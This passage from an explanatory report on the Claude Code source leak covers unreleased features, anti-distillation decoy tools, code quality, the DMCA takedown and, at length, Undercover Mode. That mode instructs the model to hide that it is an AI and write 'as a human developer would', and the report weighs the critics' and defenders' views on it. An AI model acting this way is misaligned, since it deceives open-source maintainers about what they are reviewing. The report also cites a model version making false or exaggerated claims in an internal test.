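PC World, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions*, called the list "one of the stranger bits" of the leak. It was also one of the easiest parts to understand, which probably helps explain why it attracted so much attention.

### KAIROS and the unreleased features

People who cared about Anthropic's business paid more attention to the feature flags. Kilo counted 44 flags for unreleased features. People discussed KAIROS the most, a version of Claude Code that keeps running in the background.

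Ordinary Claude Code waits for the user to type. With KAIROS switched on, the harness sends the model a short automatic message, called a tick, whenever no user message is waiting. The model then either acts or goes back to sleep. AkitaOnRails found that KAIROS postpones any action that would hold up the user's work for more than 15 seconds. KAIROS also has tools, missing from the public version, that send the user files and notifications and follow proposed code changes on GitHub.

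According to Liu and colleagues, KAIROS takes more initiative when the user has switched to another window and consults the user more after they return. Liu and colleagues connected this to earlier research in which assistants that acted unprompted helped people complete 12 to 18% more tasks, but people liked them less when they interrupted often. KAIROS also has to weigh the cost of waking up against the cost of sleeping too long. Every tick that wakes the model is a paid request, but after five minutes without use the server discards its stored copy of the conversation, and processing the conversation again is expensive.

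A related feature, autoDream, tidies Claude Code's notes about a user and a project. It starts only if at least 24 hours and five sessions have passed since its last run and no other copy is running. It looks through the notes and recent records, merges what is new, deletes facts that later ones contradict, and trims the index to under 200 lines. AkitaOnRails admired the design of the memory, in which a short index stays in the model's context and points to longer files that the model opens only when needed. The model is also supposed to treat the notes as hints that may be out of date and check them against the actual code.

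The flags covered several other projects:

- Ultraplan would send a difficult planning task to a remote copy of Claude for up to 30 minutes, after which the user could approve the plan in a browser.
- Coordinator Mode would let one agent hand out work to several others.
- A voice interface would let people speak to Claude Code.

Programmers were struck by how Coordinator Mode worked. *What the Community Actually Found Inside* reports that ordinary code starts the helpers and collects their results, but the strategy for dividing up the work is in about 258 lines of written instructions to the model. One of these instructions is "Parallelism is your superpower."

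People who thought the leaked product plans were a bigger loss than the code cited KAIROS as their main example. According to WeAreDevelopers, the newsletter Latent Space agreed, because Anthropic could at least rewrite its code.

How much they learned depends on how close these features were to release. AkitaOnRails insisted that they were "real code" and not vaporware, meaning products that are announced but never delivered. Kim found it hard to tell how far along KAIROS was. Kim's caution seems right, because companies often build things and then drop them. Two weeks after the leak, Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not confirm that KAIROS was active in any version Anthropic had released. They also warned that people cannot tell from source code which flags a company has switched on.

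A feature behind a flag is not necessarily secret. Auto mode, in which a separate AI check approves some actions so the user does not have to, was behind a flag in the leaked code, but Anthropic has described it in an article. VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, the project page for Liu and colleagues' paper, lists that article among the company's official publications.

The files also contained notes about Anthropic's models, under the codenames Capybara, Fennec and Numbat. The most awkward was a test result showing that one version of Capybara had made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. *Inside Claude Code* took this to mean that Anthropic had tuned the newer version to jump to conclusions, but the figures show only that the model got worse on one internal test. They don't show why, or whether Anthropic ever released that version.

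### Buddy and the loading screen

Buddy is a small animal that lives in the terminal and comments on the user's work. People compared it to a Tamagotchi, the Japanese electronic pet of the 1990s. There are 18 species, some rarer than others. Each animal has scores for debugging, patience, chaos, wisdom and snark, and can wear one of eight hats.

Claude Code assigns each user an animal by feeding their account ID into a formula. The formula produces numbers that look random but are always the same for a given ID. These numbers determine the animal's species and the rest of its appearance, so a user who reinstalls the program gets the same animal back. Claude writes the animal's personality when it first hatches.

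Buddy was one of the few findings that nearly everybody enjoyed, though some thought it was more than a joke. *Inside Claude Code* presumed that Anthropic wanted it to increase use of the product. Kim guessed that it was an April Fools' joke, but AkitaOnRails reported that the April preview was due to lead to a full launch in May, which suggests a more serious plan.

Anthropic released Buddy for April Fools' Day, making it the clearest case of a leaked feature that later shipped. The leak had revealed the surprise less than a day earlier.

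Claude Code displays one of 187 loading-screen verbs while the user waits, so anyone who used it often had already seen dozens of them. The leak let people read the full list, which includes "ruminating", "hullaballooing", "razzmatazzing" and "flibbertigibbeting".

Wes Bos, who posted the list on X, also noticed that Claude Code generates random four-character labels for its own use and checks them against 25 swear words to avoid producing a rude one by accident (Kilo reported both discoveries). The program also checks for bad language from its users.

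### The decoy tools

Anthropic had also prepared for competitors who might distil Claude by training their own models on its recorded answers. Records of an agent's work are particularly useful for this because they show which tool the model chose at each step and what it did with the result.

The leaked code contained a setting that signals Anthropic's server to add descriptions of fake tools to the real ones. Anyone recording the traffic would capture the fake tools too. *What the Community Actually Found Inside* explained that a model trained on those recordings might learn to call tools that do not exist. Such a model would waste steps on calls that could only fail.

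In a second measure, the server replaces the text Claude writes between tool calls with a summary, so a recording would contain less of the model's reasoning.

Kim expected people to see the decoys as either a smart defence or anti-competitive behaviour, depending on their views on distillation. Kilo, a competitor of Claude Code, expected such measures to become normal across the industry.

There was more agreement that the decoys were weak. AkitaOnRails called them another layer of friction, not perfect protection. Kim thought Anthropic's real protection was probably the law. Some commenters believed the decoys lost their value as soon as the leak made them public, since they worked best on people who did not know about them. That may be too strong, because a careless copier could still collect fake tools. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often the company used the decoys or whether they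 ever spoiled a competitor's model.

### Limits that users had not known about

Some discoveries were immediately useful to customers. The X user iamfakeguru listed seven of them in a thread, which AkitaOnRails summarised. Claude Code reads at most 2,000 lines of a file at a time and cuts off tool results after 50,000 characters. If the user asks about something further down a long file, the model may answer without having seen it.

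Users can leave standing instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, and iamfakeguru published a version with ten rules based on the leak. The rules tell the model to read long files in sections, reread a file before editing it, and run checks before reporting a task as finished.

AkitaOnRails wrote that Claude Code adds this file to Anthropic's system prompt. VILA-Lab found that Claude Code instead puts it in the user's side of the conversation, where the model is likely to follow it but may not. If VILA-Lab is right, users who rely on the ten rules should still check the model's work.

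### Was it good code?

Critics of Anthropic's code pointed to one function in the file print.ts that was 3,167 lines long, more than half the file. A function is a named block of code that does one job, and programmers try to keep it short so that other people can understand and test it. This one had up to 12 levels of nesting, or conditions inside other conditions. The blogger at AkitaOnRails, who thinks a function should be split up once it passes 50 lines, doubted that anyone could review files like that with confidence.

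A comment that an Anthropic programmer left in the code on 10 March gave critics a more concrete problem to point to. Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so Claude Code summarises the older parts of a long conversation to make room. When a summary failed, the program tried again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The comment recorded 1,279 sessions with at least 50 failures in a row, including one with 3,272. The retries were wasting about 250,000 calls to the model every day.

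Anthropic fixed the problem with three lines of code. After three failures in a row, Claude Code stops trying to summarise for the rest of the session.

People drew opposite conclusions from this. Critics thought a company that charges customers by usage should have had such a limit from the start. But the comment shows that somebody had measured the waste, found the cause and written both down for colleagues. The leaked version already included the fix, although some later accounts described the bug as unfixed. The comment did not include the total number of calls, so nobody could tell what share the 250,000 wasted calls made up.

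NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* (2026) linked the long function to Boris Cherny's boasts about AI-written code, including one in December about 40,000 new lines in 30 days. Critics thought the leak showed the results of working that way. AkitaOnRails thought the function looked like the work of people who let an AI keep adding code and never cleaned it up.

This is plausible, but the leak cannot confirm it, because a source map contains a program's finished text and not the history of who changed what. Programmers wrote enormous functions long before they had AI to help. Cherny's 40,000 lines would also be less than a tenth of the codebase, even if all of them were still there in March.

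Another accusation, which *What 163K Lines of TypeScript Reveal About Anthropic's Engineering* repeated from Reddit, was that Anthropic had no tests, the small programs that check whether other code works. The leak does not show whether this is true, because the source map covered only the files that went into the published program, and companies do not normally put their tests there.

Admirers of the code mostly talked about caching. The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the whole conversation each time. Anthropic's servers can keep a processed copy of the beginning and reuse it, provided that not a single character has changed. VILA-Lab, citing Anthropic's prices, reports that storing text this way costs 125% of the normal rate and reusing it costs 10%.

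Caching saves a lot of money. AI companies measure text in word fragments called tokens. Sending a 100,000-token conversation ten times at the normal rate costs as much as processing a million tokens, ignoring whatever each new message adds. With caching, the first request costs the equivalent of 125,000 tokens and the other nine cost 10,000 each, for a total of 215,000. But if the harness changes one word near the beginning, the server has to process almost everything again.

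Claude Code's developers had clearly thought hard about caching. The program watches for 14 things that could invalidate the cache, and one function has "DANGEROUS" in its name to warn programmers that using it may do so. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* praised the caching, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a later comparison of eleven coding agents, also noted how aggressively Claude Code pursues it. Around the time of the leak, however, users reported caching bugs that made some tokens cost 10 to 20 times as much as they should have.

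*Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* also praised the 23 checks that Claude Code makes before it runs a command on the user's computer. A mistake in these checks could let a command delete files or give control to an attacker. Some checks look for obscure tricks, such as invisible characters in a command. However, VILA-Lab found that the program skipped this analysis for extremely long commands, because checking every part would have made it freeze.

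The most popular verdict came from GPT-5.4, which gave the code 6.5 out of 10 and, in the version that thekitze posted, added, "This is not junior spaghetti. This is staff-engineer spaghetti". Spaghetti is programmers' slang for tangled code, and a staff engineer is a very senior one. A single score from one model is poor evidence of quality, and the same model might well give a different score if asked again. The phrase probably caught on because people had already seen clever, expensive engineering in some parts of the program and an unreadable function elsewhere.

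AkitaOnRails contrasted the score with Claude Code's large revenue. The contrast could also mean that customers care little about the state of the code as long as the product works. Untidy code mainly hurts the people who have to change it later. Anthropic's almost daily releases suggest that the untidy code had not yet slowed the company down much, though they don't show how many bugs each release contained.

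### Where the 1.6% figure came from

The amount of code puzzled people who thought of Claude Code as little more than an interface to a model. One Hacker News commenter, who ran a business on a web application of about 50,000 lines, called half a million lines "insane" for a program of this kind. A popular answer was that only 1.6% of the code related to AI and the rest was ordinary software for managing files, permissions and memory.

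The figure was circulating within two days of the leak. Kilo used it on 2 April and credited Republic World, an Indian news site. On 14 April Liu and colleagues repeated it in their paper as an estimate of how much of the code was "decision logic". They attributed the number to "community analysis", without naming anyone, and did not count the lines themselves. They classed such claims as reconstructed, not verified in the code.

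The paper's project page, from VILA-Lab, drops this caution and opens by saying that "only 1.6%" of the codebase is AI decision logic. The figure came from an unknown source and no researcher had measured it, but in June Semafor presented it as a finding that "a little-noticed research paper from April explains".

The figure's meaning had also changed as it was repeated. Kilo wrote about code that "directly involves the AI model itself", while the paper was about code that makes decisions, which could be quite different lines of code. Nspirement put conventional code at roughly 90%, which would leave about six times as much for AI.

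The percentage of the code that is AI depends on what people count as AI. At 1.6%, it would be about 8,200 of the 512,000 lines. The written instructions for Coordinator Mode are not program code in the usual sense, but they determine how the agents work together. The feature that summarises old conversations needs ordinary code to start it and a model to do the summarising. Counting both as AI would give a higher figure than counting both as infrastructure.

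Most of the harness is conventional software, and the 1.6% figure became popular because it was a memorable way to make that point. But the figure is a poor guide to how much of Claude Code's ability comes from the model, because sending a request to Claude takes only a few lines of code, no matter how much work the model then does.

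## The dispute over Undercover Mode

Undercover Mode is a setting for Anthropic staff that keeps internal names and any sign of AI help out of their contributions to public software projects. Kilo thought it got more attention than any other finding, although Hacker News users talked more about the list of swear words. Unlike that list, Undercover Mode affected people who might never have used Claude Code, namely the maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project.

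Undercover Mode also prompted the most obvious joke about the leak. *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* made an early version of it, saying that Anthropic "built a whole subsystem" to stop its AI from revealing codenames and then published everything itself. *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain* (2026) was sharper: "The AI was better at keeping secrets than its creators." The joke is a little unfair, because the feature has nothing to do with npm packages.

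### What the file does

The feature's main file, undercover.ts, is about 90 lines long. When programmers finish a change, they save it as a commit with a short message explaining it, and then offer it to the project in a pull request. Claude Code can write the text for both. In Undercover Mode, the harness gives the model extra instructions that include the line "Do not blow your cover." The blog post *Do Not Blow Your Cover* reproduces the list of things Claude must leave out:

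- codenames of Anthropic's models, such as Capybara
- version numbers of unreleased models
- names of internal repositories and projects
- internal tools, chat channels and short links
- the phrase "Claude Code" and any mention that the writer is an AI
- "Co-Authored-By" lines and any other credit

The instructions also tell Claude to write commit messages "as a human developer would", a phrase that critics quoted often.

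Anthropic backed up its instructions to the model with code. According to *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, a technical account on the blog finisky.github.io, this code deletes the credit line whatever the user's settings are. The harness also stops telling Claude which model it is, so Claude has less to reveal. The Hacker News user tacone had needed a similar backup, a script to remove the credit when a model added it despite being told never to.

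Undercover Mode is on unless Claude Code has confirmed that it is working in one of roughly 20 to 30 private Anthropic repositories. This means it is also on in folders outside any repository and while the check is still running. Staff can force it on but not off. In this mode, Claude Code gives Claude instructions stating that it is in a public repository, but never checks whether that is true or what the project's rules on AI are.

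Anthropic's build process removes Undercover Mode from the public version of Claude Code, so customers never had it. The leak exposed it because the source map contained the original files. Dora (2026), in *Claude Code Undercover Mode*, an article on the site of the AI company WaveSpeed, complained that some coverage had obscured the feature's absence from the public version.

### The same bug fix with and without credit

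Suppose an Anthropic employee asks Claude to fix a bug in a public project, checks the result and submits it with the commit message "Fix race condition in file watcher initialization", one of the file's examples of a good message. Claude Code would normally add a line beginning "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6" and a note in the pull request saying that Claude Code had generated it, but Undercover Mode removes both.

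| What the maintainer wants to know | With the usual credit | In Undercover Mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the change is for | The message explains it | The message explains it |
| Who submitted it | The employee's account | The employee's account |
| Whether an AI helped | Yes | Cannot tell |
| Which model helped | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cannot tell |
| How much the AI wrote | Usually cannot tell | Cannot tell |
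| Whether a person checked the code | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The credit line therefore gives a maintainer less information than the argument about it might suggest, but some reviewers find it useful. On Hacker News, rogerrogerr wanted AI code marked because it "makes different kinds of mistakes" and needs a different kind of review. Another commenter warned that AI-written code can look as if a competent person had thought it through when nobody had. Maintainers who do not want any AI code can reject it only if they know that AI wrote it.

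Undercover Mode controls only what Claude writes, so an employee could still tell the maintainers about Claude in a comment or an email. The leaked code shows that Anthropic removed the automatic disclosure, but not whether its staff told maintainers themselves.

### The argument about deception

Within hours, the user BoppreH objected that the mode "also pretends to be human, which I'm less ok with", in a comment that Ludditus copied. Alex Kim drew the same distinction in an analysis that Scientific American quoted: "Hiding internal codenames is reasonable," but "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing."

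Critics thought that maintainers, who have limited time and are often unpaid, should at least know what they were reviewing. mikkupikku called hiding the AI's role "a deliberate lie of omission" and argued that it would be wrong even if every reason for rejecting AI code were bad. mikkupikku compared it to frying a veggie burger in bacon grease, which is wrong even if the cook thinks vegetarians are silly. The comparison works well for projects that have said they don't want AI code, but it is weaker for projects that have never raised the issue.

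*Do Not Blow Your Cover* went further and accused Anthropic of using maintainers as unpaid testers. It cited the instructions, which give "opus-4-7" and "sonnet-4-8" as examples of version numbers to hide. The blogger concluded that those unreleased models were already contributing to public projects, and suggested that Mythos was too. But a programmer could have written the examples by guessing the next version numbers. The examples show that Anthropic was worried about staff using unreleased models on public code, but they don't show that any particular model had contributed to a project.

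The mode was more embarrassing for Anthropic than it would have been for most companies. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude that sets out how the model should behave, including that it should be honest and not deceive people. Telling an AI to write as a human would, and not to blow its cover, is harder to reconcile with that document than leaving out a credit line, which is not a false statement and which many programmers do. Dora did not think the decision was cynical, but suspected that nobody at Anthropic had looked at it with transparency in mind.

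Kilo also cited the engineering blog Layer5, which raised the broader worry of what else a tool might hide if it was willing to hide its identity. But Claude Code hid its identity because Anthropic told it to, so the mode is evidence about the company's choices and not about whether Claude hides things on its own.

### Do codenames explain the missing credit?

Defenders usually said that the file exists to protect internal information. On Hacker News, hombre_fatal called the affair a "nothingburger" and accused people of fantasising about the name instead of reading the details. Another user, quoted by Kilo, thought the name sounded spooky but the file was largely about hiding things like project names. Dora, who criticised the mode, agreed that stripping codenames from public messages was reasonable.

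They were right about most of the file, since four of the six items on the list are internal information. According to a comment in the code, staff cannot turn the mode off because codenames might leak. Once a codename is in a public project's history, other people may copy it before anyone can remove it.

The last two items cover more than internal information, and mzajc quoted them in reply to commenters who thought the mode hid nothing else. Anthropic advertises Claude Code by name, and Boris Cherny had boasted publicly that AI wrote nearly all the company's code. One of the forbidden examples credits Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

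A defender could answer that the credit line normally names the model, so an employee testing an unreleased one might accidentally reveal its codename. But Claude Code already prevented such leaks. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* explains that if the program does not recognise a model, it puts a public model's name in the credit line instead. Anthropic could also have shortened the line to "Claude".

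A complete ban on credit may still have seemed safer because it is simpler than a rule with exceptions. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* treats missing credit as a minor cost compared with a leaked codename. If Anthropic's programmers agreed, they may have removed the credit as a precaution, without meaning to deceive anybody. That would explain the missing credit line, but not why Claude must avoid any mention of being an AI.

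Other defenders argued that nobody owed maintainers a credit line. Claude Code's customers can turn theirs off in the settings, as can users of GitHub's Copilot, a competing tool. hnbad compared the line to "Sent from my iPhone", an advertisement that Apple adds to people's emails. Others asked whether they should also credit their linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes. One person replied that a linter "does not open you up to compliance and copyright issues".

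The comparison with customers is only partly convincing. Customers choose to remove the credit, whereas Anthropic made that choice for its staff and gave them no setting to reverse it. But in both cases the maintainer sees no credit, and far more people can use the customer setting. If undisclosed AI code is a problem for open source, Undercover Mode is probably a small part of it.

### What projects required

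Open-source projects had no common rule about AI in 2026. Dora described two opposite policies. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, banned AI-generated contributions. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, allowed them but required contributors to disclose AI assistance with an "Assisted-by:" tag.

The bug fix in the example would break QEMU's rule with or without a credit line, but with the line, the maintainers would know to reject it. Fedora could accept the fix if the employee manually added the tag that Undercover Mode would have stopped Claude from adding.

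Many other projects rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement in which contributors certify their right to submit their work. It was written for human authors, and Dora reported that QEMU had banned AI code largely because it was unclear how the certificate applied. Contributors may not know whether a model has reproduced someone else's code, or whether anyone owns the copyright in what it wrote. The certificate covers rights, not tools, so leaving out Claude's name would not automatically make it false, but it would keep the maintainer from asking about those rights.

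In *banning all Anthropic employees*, the developer who runs joeyh.name announced a ban on contributions from everyone who worked for Anthropic, including contractors, because the company was making tools that "explicitly lie about the origin of patches". The developer urged every project that uses the certificate to do the same and asked whether anyone had a list of employees. The ban would also exclude staff who had never used Claude on a public project, but a maintainer could not tell them from the others.

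The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have created the mode in response to projects that reject AI code. *Do Not Blow Your Cover* stated this as fact. Nothing in the published parts of the file supports it. The mode treats projects that welcome AI the same way as projects that ban it, which fits a general precaution better than a plan to get around bans. The effect on a project with a ban would be the same whatever Anthropic's motive.

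### No known cases and no explanation

Nobody appears to have publicly identified a real contribution made in Undercover Mode. When *Do Not Blow Your Cover* appeared in the days after the leak, its author knew of no maintainer who had announced finding one.

Contributions made with Undercover Mode would be difficult to identify. GitHub shows some members of Anthropic's organisation, so a maintainer could look through their past contributions. But a missing credit line could mean that the employee had used Undercover Mode, had turned off credit in an older version, or had written the code by hand. Style is also weak evidence. One Hacker News commenter thought AI code was "pretty damn obvious" from its neat comments on every function, but another replied that they had been writing comments like that for years.

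Anthropic does not appear to have explained the mode. It did not respond to Scientific American, and it declined to comment on The Register's article, which also covered much else. Dora found no statement about the mode either.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has since changed or dropped the feature. Customers cannot find out by inspecting a newer version of Claude Code, because the public version does not include the feature.

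## The copyright takedown that removed 8,100 repositories

Late on 31 March, Anthropic's lawyers sent GitHub a formal request to remove the leaked code under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US copyright law. The notice named a repository belonging to the user nirholas and nearly 100 forks. GitHub then disabled about 8,100 repositories, including many that had nothing to do with the leak. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew its claim against all but 97 of them.

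### How GitHub handles a copyright complaint

A website that hosts other people's files can be liable if those files infringe copyright, and damages in the United States can reach $150,000 per claim. The DMCA protects the website as long as it follows a set procedure for removing material. GitHub therefore checks that a notice is complete, but leaves the two sides and their lawyers to argue about whether the claim is true.

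Before complaining, the copyright owner is supposed to investigate and consider whether the copying is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. The owner then swears to the claim under penalty of perjury. If the complaint is about part of a repository, GitHub gives the user about one business day to change it. If the owner claims that everything in the repository infringes, GitHub skips this step and disables the repository. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic's lawyer claimed that all of nirholas's repository infringed, so GitHub's rules did not require a warning.

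A user who thinks a repository was removed by mistake can send a counter notice. GitHub restores the repository after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court first. Even a developer who clearly had not infringed copyright could therefore lose a repository for up to two weeks.

Forks complicate takedowns because GitHub's system links them to the original. According to GitHub's 2014 blog post *A Better DMCA Process*, disabling one repository in a network of forks automatically disables all the others. GitHub thought this was unfair to people who had changed their forks, so it began requiring copyright owners to identify each fork they objected to. It also promised to split up a network when a notice left out some of its forks.

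GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories, which would take a long time to check one by one. Its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* provides a statement in which the owner must swear that they have reviewed a "representative number" of forks and believe that all or most of them are "infringing to the same extent as the parent repository". GitHub may then consider disabling the entire network. Anthropic made this claim in its notice, and GitHub disabled the whole network.

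### Why forks of Anthropic's own repository disappeared

Anthropic keeps a public GitHub repository for Claude Code, which contained documentation and examples but not the tool's private source code. GitHub's terms of service allow users to fork any public repository, and many had forked this one. A commenter under Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) said that people fork a project to show support for it or to help find bugs.

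On 1 April some of these people began receiving takedown emails, which one person compared to "getting a parking ticket for using a public sidewalk". Danila Poyarkov reported on X that GitHub had taken down a plain fork of the public repository. Daniel San's fork had only documentation, examples and skills, which are written instructions telling Claude how to do a particular task. Theo Browne, a developer known online as t3.gg, had forked the repository to propose a change to one skill.

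GitHub could have disabled these forks along with nirholas's repository only if they were all in the same network. Most likely, nirholas had forked Anthropic's public repository and then put the leaked code into the fork. The network would then have had Anthropic's repository at the top and thousands of forks below it, including nirholas's, which had forks of its own. Anthropic wanted to remove only nirholas's fork and the forks made from it, but GitHub disabled the others too.

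The required sentence fit this situation poorly. It compares the forks with "the parent repository", which makes sense when all the forks came from the repository in the complaint. Here the original parent was a repository that Anthropic had published deliberately and still wanted people to use.

GitHub publishes the notices it acts on, so a mistaken complaint can also publicly link a developer's name to an accusation. GitHub says in the introduction to its archive that a notice there does not mean the user did anything wrong.

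### From 8,100 repositories to 97

GitHub at first said the removal covered an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", according to a PCMag report excerpted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Anthropic then limited its claim to nirholas's repository and 96 forks listed by address, and GitHub could restore the rest.

The 97 remaining targets were about 1.2% of the repositories GitHub had disabled, but the share containing leaked code was probably higher. The retraction covered every fork that Anthropic had not listed, whatever was in it. Some of those forks probably contained leaked code, because people were still copying nirholas's repository while the lawyers were preparing the notice. Nobody has published a count of what the 8,100 repositories contained. Copies that people had uploaded separately were not in the fork network.

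Many news reports nevertheless treated the larger number as a count of copies. *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* (Currier, 2026) reproduced the opening of the Wall Street Journal's article, which described the removal of "more than 8,000 copies and adaptations" of the source code. The Decoder made the same mistake in its headline, *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. GitHub may well have hosted more than 8,000 copies of the leaked code, given the fork counts for other repositories, but the takedown is not evidence that it did.

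A month later, Jenkins (2026) made another version of the error in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a post for the intellectual property blog IPKat, by mistaking the number of repositories for the number of notices. But the post's figures show how unusual the removal was. In all of 2025, GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices affecting 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. Anthropic's single complaint affected about 17% as many repositories as that year's total.

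### The takedown of 2025

Anthropic had used the same procedure a year earlier, after the February 2025 leak of Claude Code's source, and its complaints are still in GitHub's archive. That leak had also shown how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Fortune (2026).

GitHub received two takedown notices from Anthropic on 10 March 2025. The larger one covered a repository called claude-code and about 190 of its forks (GitHub, 2025). Most of the forks had kept that name, but one was called gemini-code, which suggests that somebody was adapting the tool to Google's Gemini models. The other notice covered OpenAGI, a coding assistant that a developer had built from code extracted from Claude Code (GitHub, 2025). The developer had removed the login so that anyone with a key to Anthropic's models could use it.

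| Notice | Repositories named, including the main one | Repositories disabled | Disabled for each one named |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, claude-code copy | about 190 | 438 | 2.3 |
| March 2025, OpenAGI | 12 | 15 | 1.25 |
| March 2026, nirholas's copy | 97 after the retraction | about 8,100 | about 84 |

Anthropic made the same sworn statement about a representative number of forks in both of its 2025 notices. In the larger of those cases, it had named more than two-fifths of the repositories in the network, so its claim about the rest was fairly safe. The repository in that complaint also appears to have been the parent of all the others. In 2026, Anthropic named only about one in 84 repositories, and the network included Anthropic's own repository.

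Anthropic also acted faster in 2026. In 2025 it sent two notices in the month after the leak and had to revise both at GitHub's request. In 2026 it sent one on the day of the leak, when more copies were appearing every hour. The hurry is understandable, but it left less time to check what the network contained.

### Was it DMCA abuse?

Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the removal of Browne's fork DMCA abuse and wrote that it was "neither OK, nor legal" to file a takedown against something that infringes no copyright. Boris Cherny replied, "This was not intentional, we've been working with GitHub to fix it," and added that things "should be better now". Anthropic also told the Wall Street Journal that the request had affected more accounts than intended.

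Orosz was right that the removal was unfair, but probably wrong that such a mistake is illegal. According to GitHub's guide, people can seek damages under the DMCA from someone who "knowingly" makes a false claim of infringement. Perjury also requires an intentional lie. Anthropic would have broken these rules only if its lawyer had known that most of the forks didn't infringe, and nobody has produced evidence of that. The company also had nothing to gain from removing forks of a repository it had made public, and it dropped the claim within hours.

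Cherny's explanation covers only part of what happened. Anthropic may not have meant to remove forks of its public repository, but it did ask GitHub to consider disabling a whole network. The company knew from experience what this request could do, because the same wording had led GitHub to disable 438 repositories in 2025. It was mistaken about which repositories were in the network.

A little checking would probably have caught the problem. GitHub labels each fork with the name of the repository it came from, so if nirholas's copy was a fork of Anthropic's repository, its page would have shown this. A lawyer who looked only at forks of nirholas's copy, however many there were, would not have seen a representative sample, because forks made from Anthropic's repository would have been different.

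GitHub could also have stopped the mistake. It knew how big the network was and which repository was at the top, and its policy allows but does not require it to disable a large network. It could have separated the forks Anthropic had named from the others under the approach it announced in 2014. But GitHub does not investigate forks itself, and it risks losing its legal protection if it is slow to act on a valid notice. Its exception for large networks also means that the complaints affecting the most people can get the least checking.

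Anthropic deserves more of the blame because it swore to a claim about thousands of repositories and GitHub took its word for it. Under GitHub's rule, an error about one network then led to thousands of removals. Browne, San and Poyarkov did nothing to cause either mistake.

Some critics blamed the law itself. Jenkins cited the objection that it lets people remove material "without any kind of evidence", let alone a judge's order. Developers had suggested making complainants pay a refundable deposit. A deposit might discourage careless complaints from people with little money, but it would hardly deter a company as rich as Anthropic unless it was very large. Requiring GitHub to check who owns the original repository before disabling a network would have done more to prevent this mistake.

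### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people cared more about who was using the takedown procedure than about the procedure itself. Anthropic had trained its models on other people's writing and was now demanding protection for its own code. TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'* took its title from a reaction on Reddit, where users also called AI models "plagiarism machines". TechRadar pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion the year before.

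Authors had sued Anthropic over the books it used to train Claude. Landymore retold the case in *Anthropic Suddenly Cares Intensely About Intellectual Property*, an article for the technology site Futurism. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from LibGen, an online library of pirated copies, and more from a site called Pirate Library Mirror. When that site launched, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann sent colleagues a link with the message "just in time!!!" The company later bought millions of used books, cut out their pages, scanned them and threw them away. In an internal document from 2024, staff wrote that they did not want people to know about the scanning.

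Programmers also complained about how AI companies had used their work. One Slashdot commenter described AI coding tools as "huge engines for regurgitating code harvested from github and stack overflow", with no credit to the people who wrote it. Another noted the irony of a company "built on other peoples works" suing for copyright infringement. Anthropic had actually sent a takedown notice, which is much easier than suing. It got thousands of repositories removed overnight without a judge looking at its claim, whereas the authors had to go to court to get their settlement.

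Landymore accepted that Anthropic had the right to request the removals. The two cases also differ in that the forks containing the leak offered Anthropic's complete files to anyone, while a model trained on a book does not normally reproduce the whole book for its users. The judge in the authors' case ruled that the training was fair use and did not object to Anthropic scanning books it had bought.

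But this defence does not cover the pirated books. Anthropic downloaded them in full without permission, much as developers did with its code, and the judge did not accept that as fair use. If anything, the developers had a better excuse, because Anthropic itself had put the code on npm. The company can reasonably argue that training a model is different from republishing a program, but it is harder to explain why its code deserved more respect than the books it took from LibGen.

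Some people on Slashdot thought Anthropic had lost its right to complain when it published the code. "You published," wrote Baron_Yam, who thought the company should learn from the mistake and move on. This is legally wrong, since publishing a work does not give up its copyright. A better legal objection is that much of Claude Code may lack copyright because an AI wrote it, but no court had ruled on that.

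### What stayed online

Landymore reported that people could still find thousands of copies of the code on GitHub after the takedown, although PiunikaWeb thought the original files had become harder to find. A notice against one network does not cover copies uploaded separately, so Anthropic would have needed to find and report each of those. It could do nothing about the copies on people's own computers.

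Many Slashdot users therefore thought the takedown was pointless. One compared it to attempts to suppress DeCSS, a DVD-unlocking program that spread widely around 2000 despite legal action by the film industry. Another was sure that Anthropic's competitors already had the code and thought the takedown might worsen the damage.

The user nomadic disagreed and called the takedown "a smart move" if Anthropic ever wanted to sue another company for using its code. Otherwise, a defendant could ask why Anthropic had not tried to have the copies removed. Someone else added that a competitor might claim to have found the code in an unlabelled repository without knowing whose it was. A quick takedown would make that excuse less believable.

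This is a better reason for the takedown than hoping to make the code secret again. But it did not require removing 8,100 repositories, since a notice against nirholas's copy and the 96 listed forks would have served the same purpose.

The notice did not stop people from rewriting the code either. The best-known rewrite, Sigrid Jin's Claw Code, was still on GitHub when Jenkins wrote about it on 30 April.

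## Claw Code, the rewrite made with AI

Claw Code started as another copy of the leaked source on GitHub. Its owner, Sigrid Jin, worked at an AI startup and was a very heavy user of Claude Code. The Wall Street Journal had reported on 21 March that he used 25 billion tokens with it in a year. Within hours of the leak, Jin replaced the copy with a rewrite in Python, a different programming language, made with an AI tool from Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

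### From TypeScript to Python to Rust

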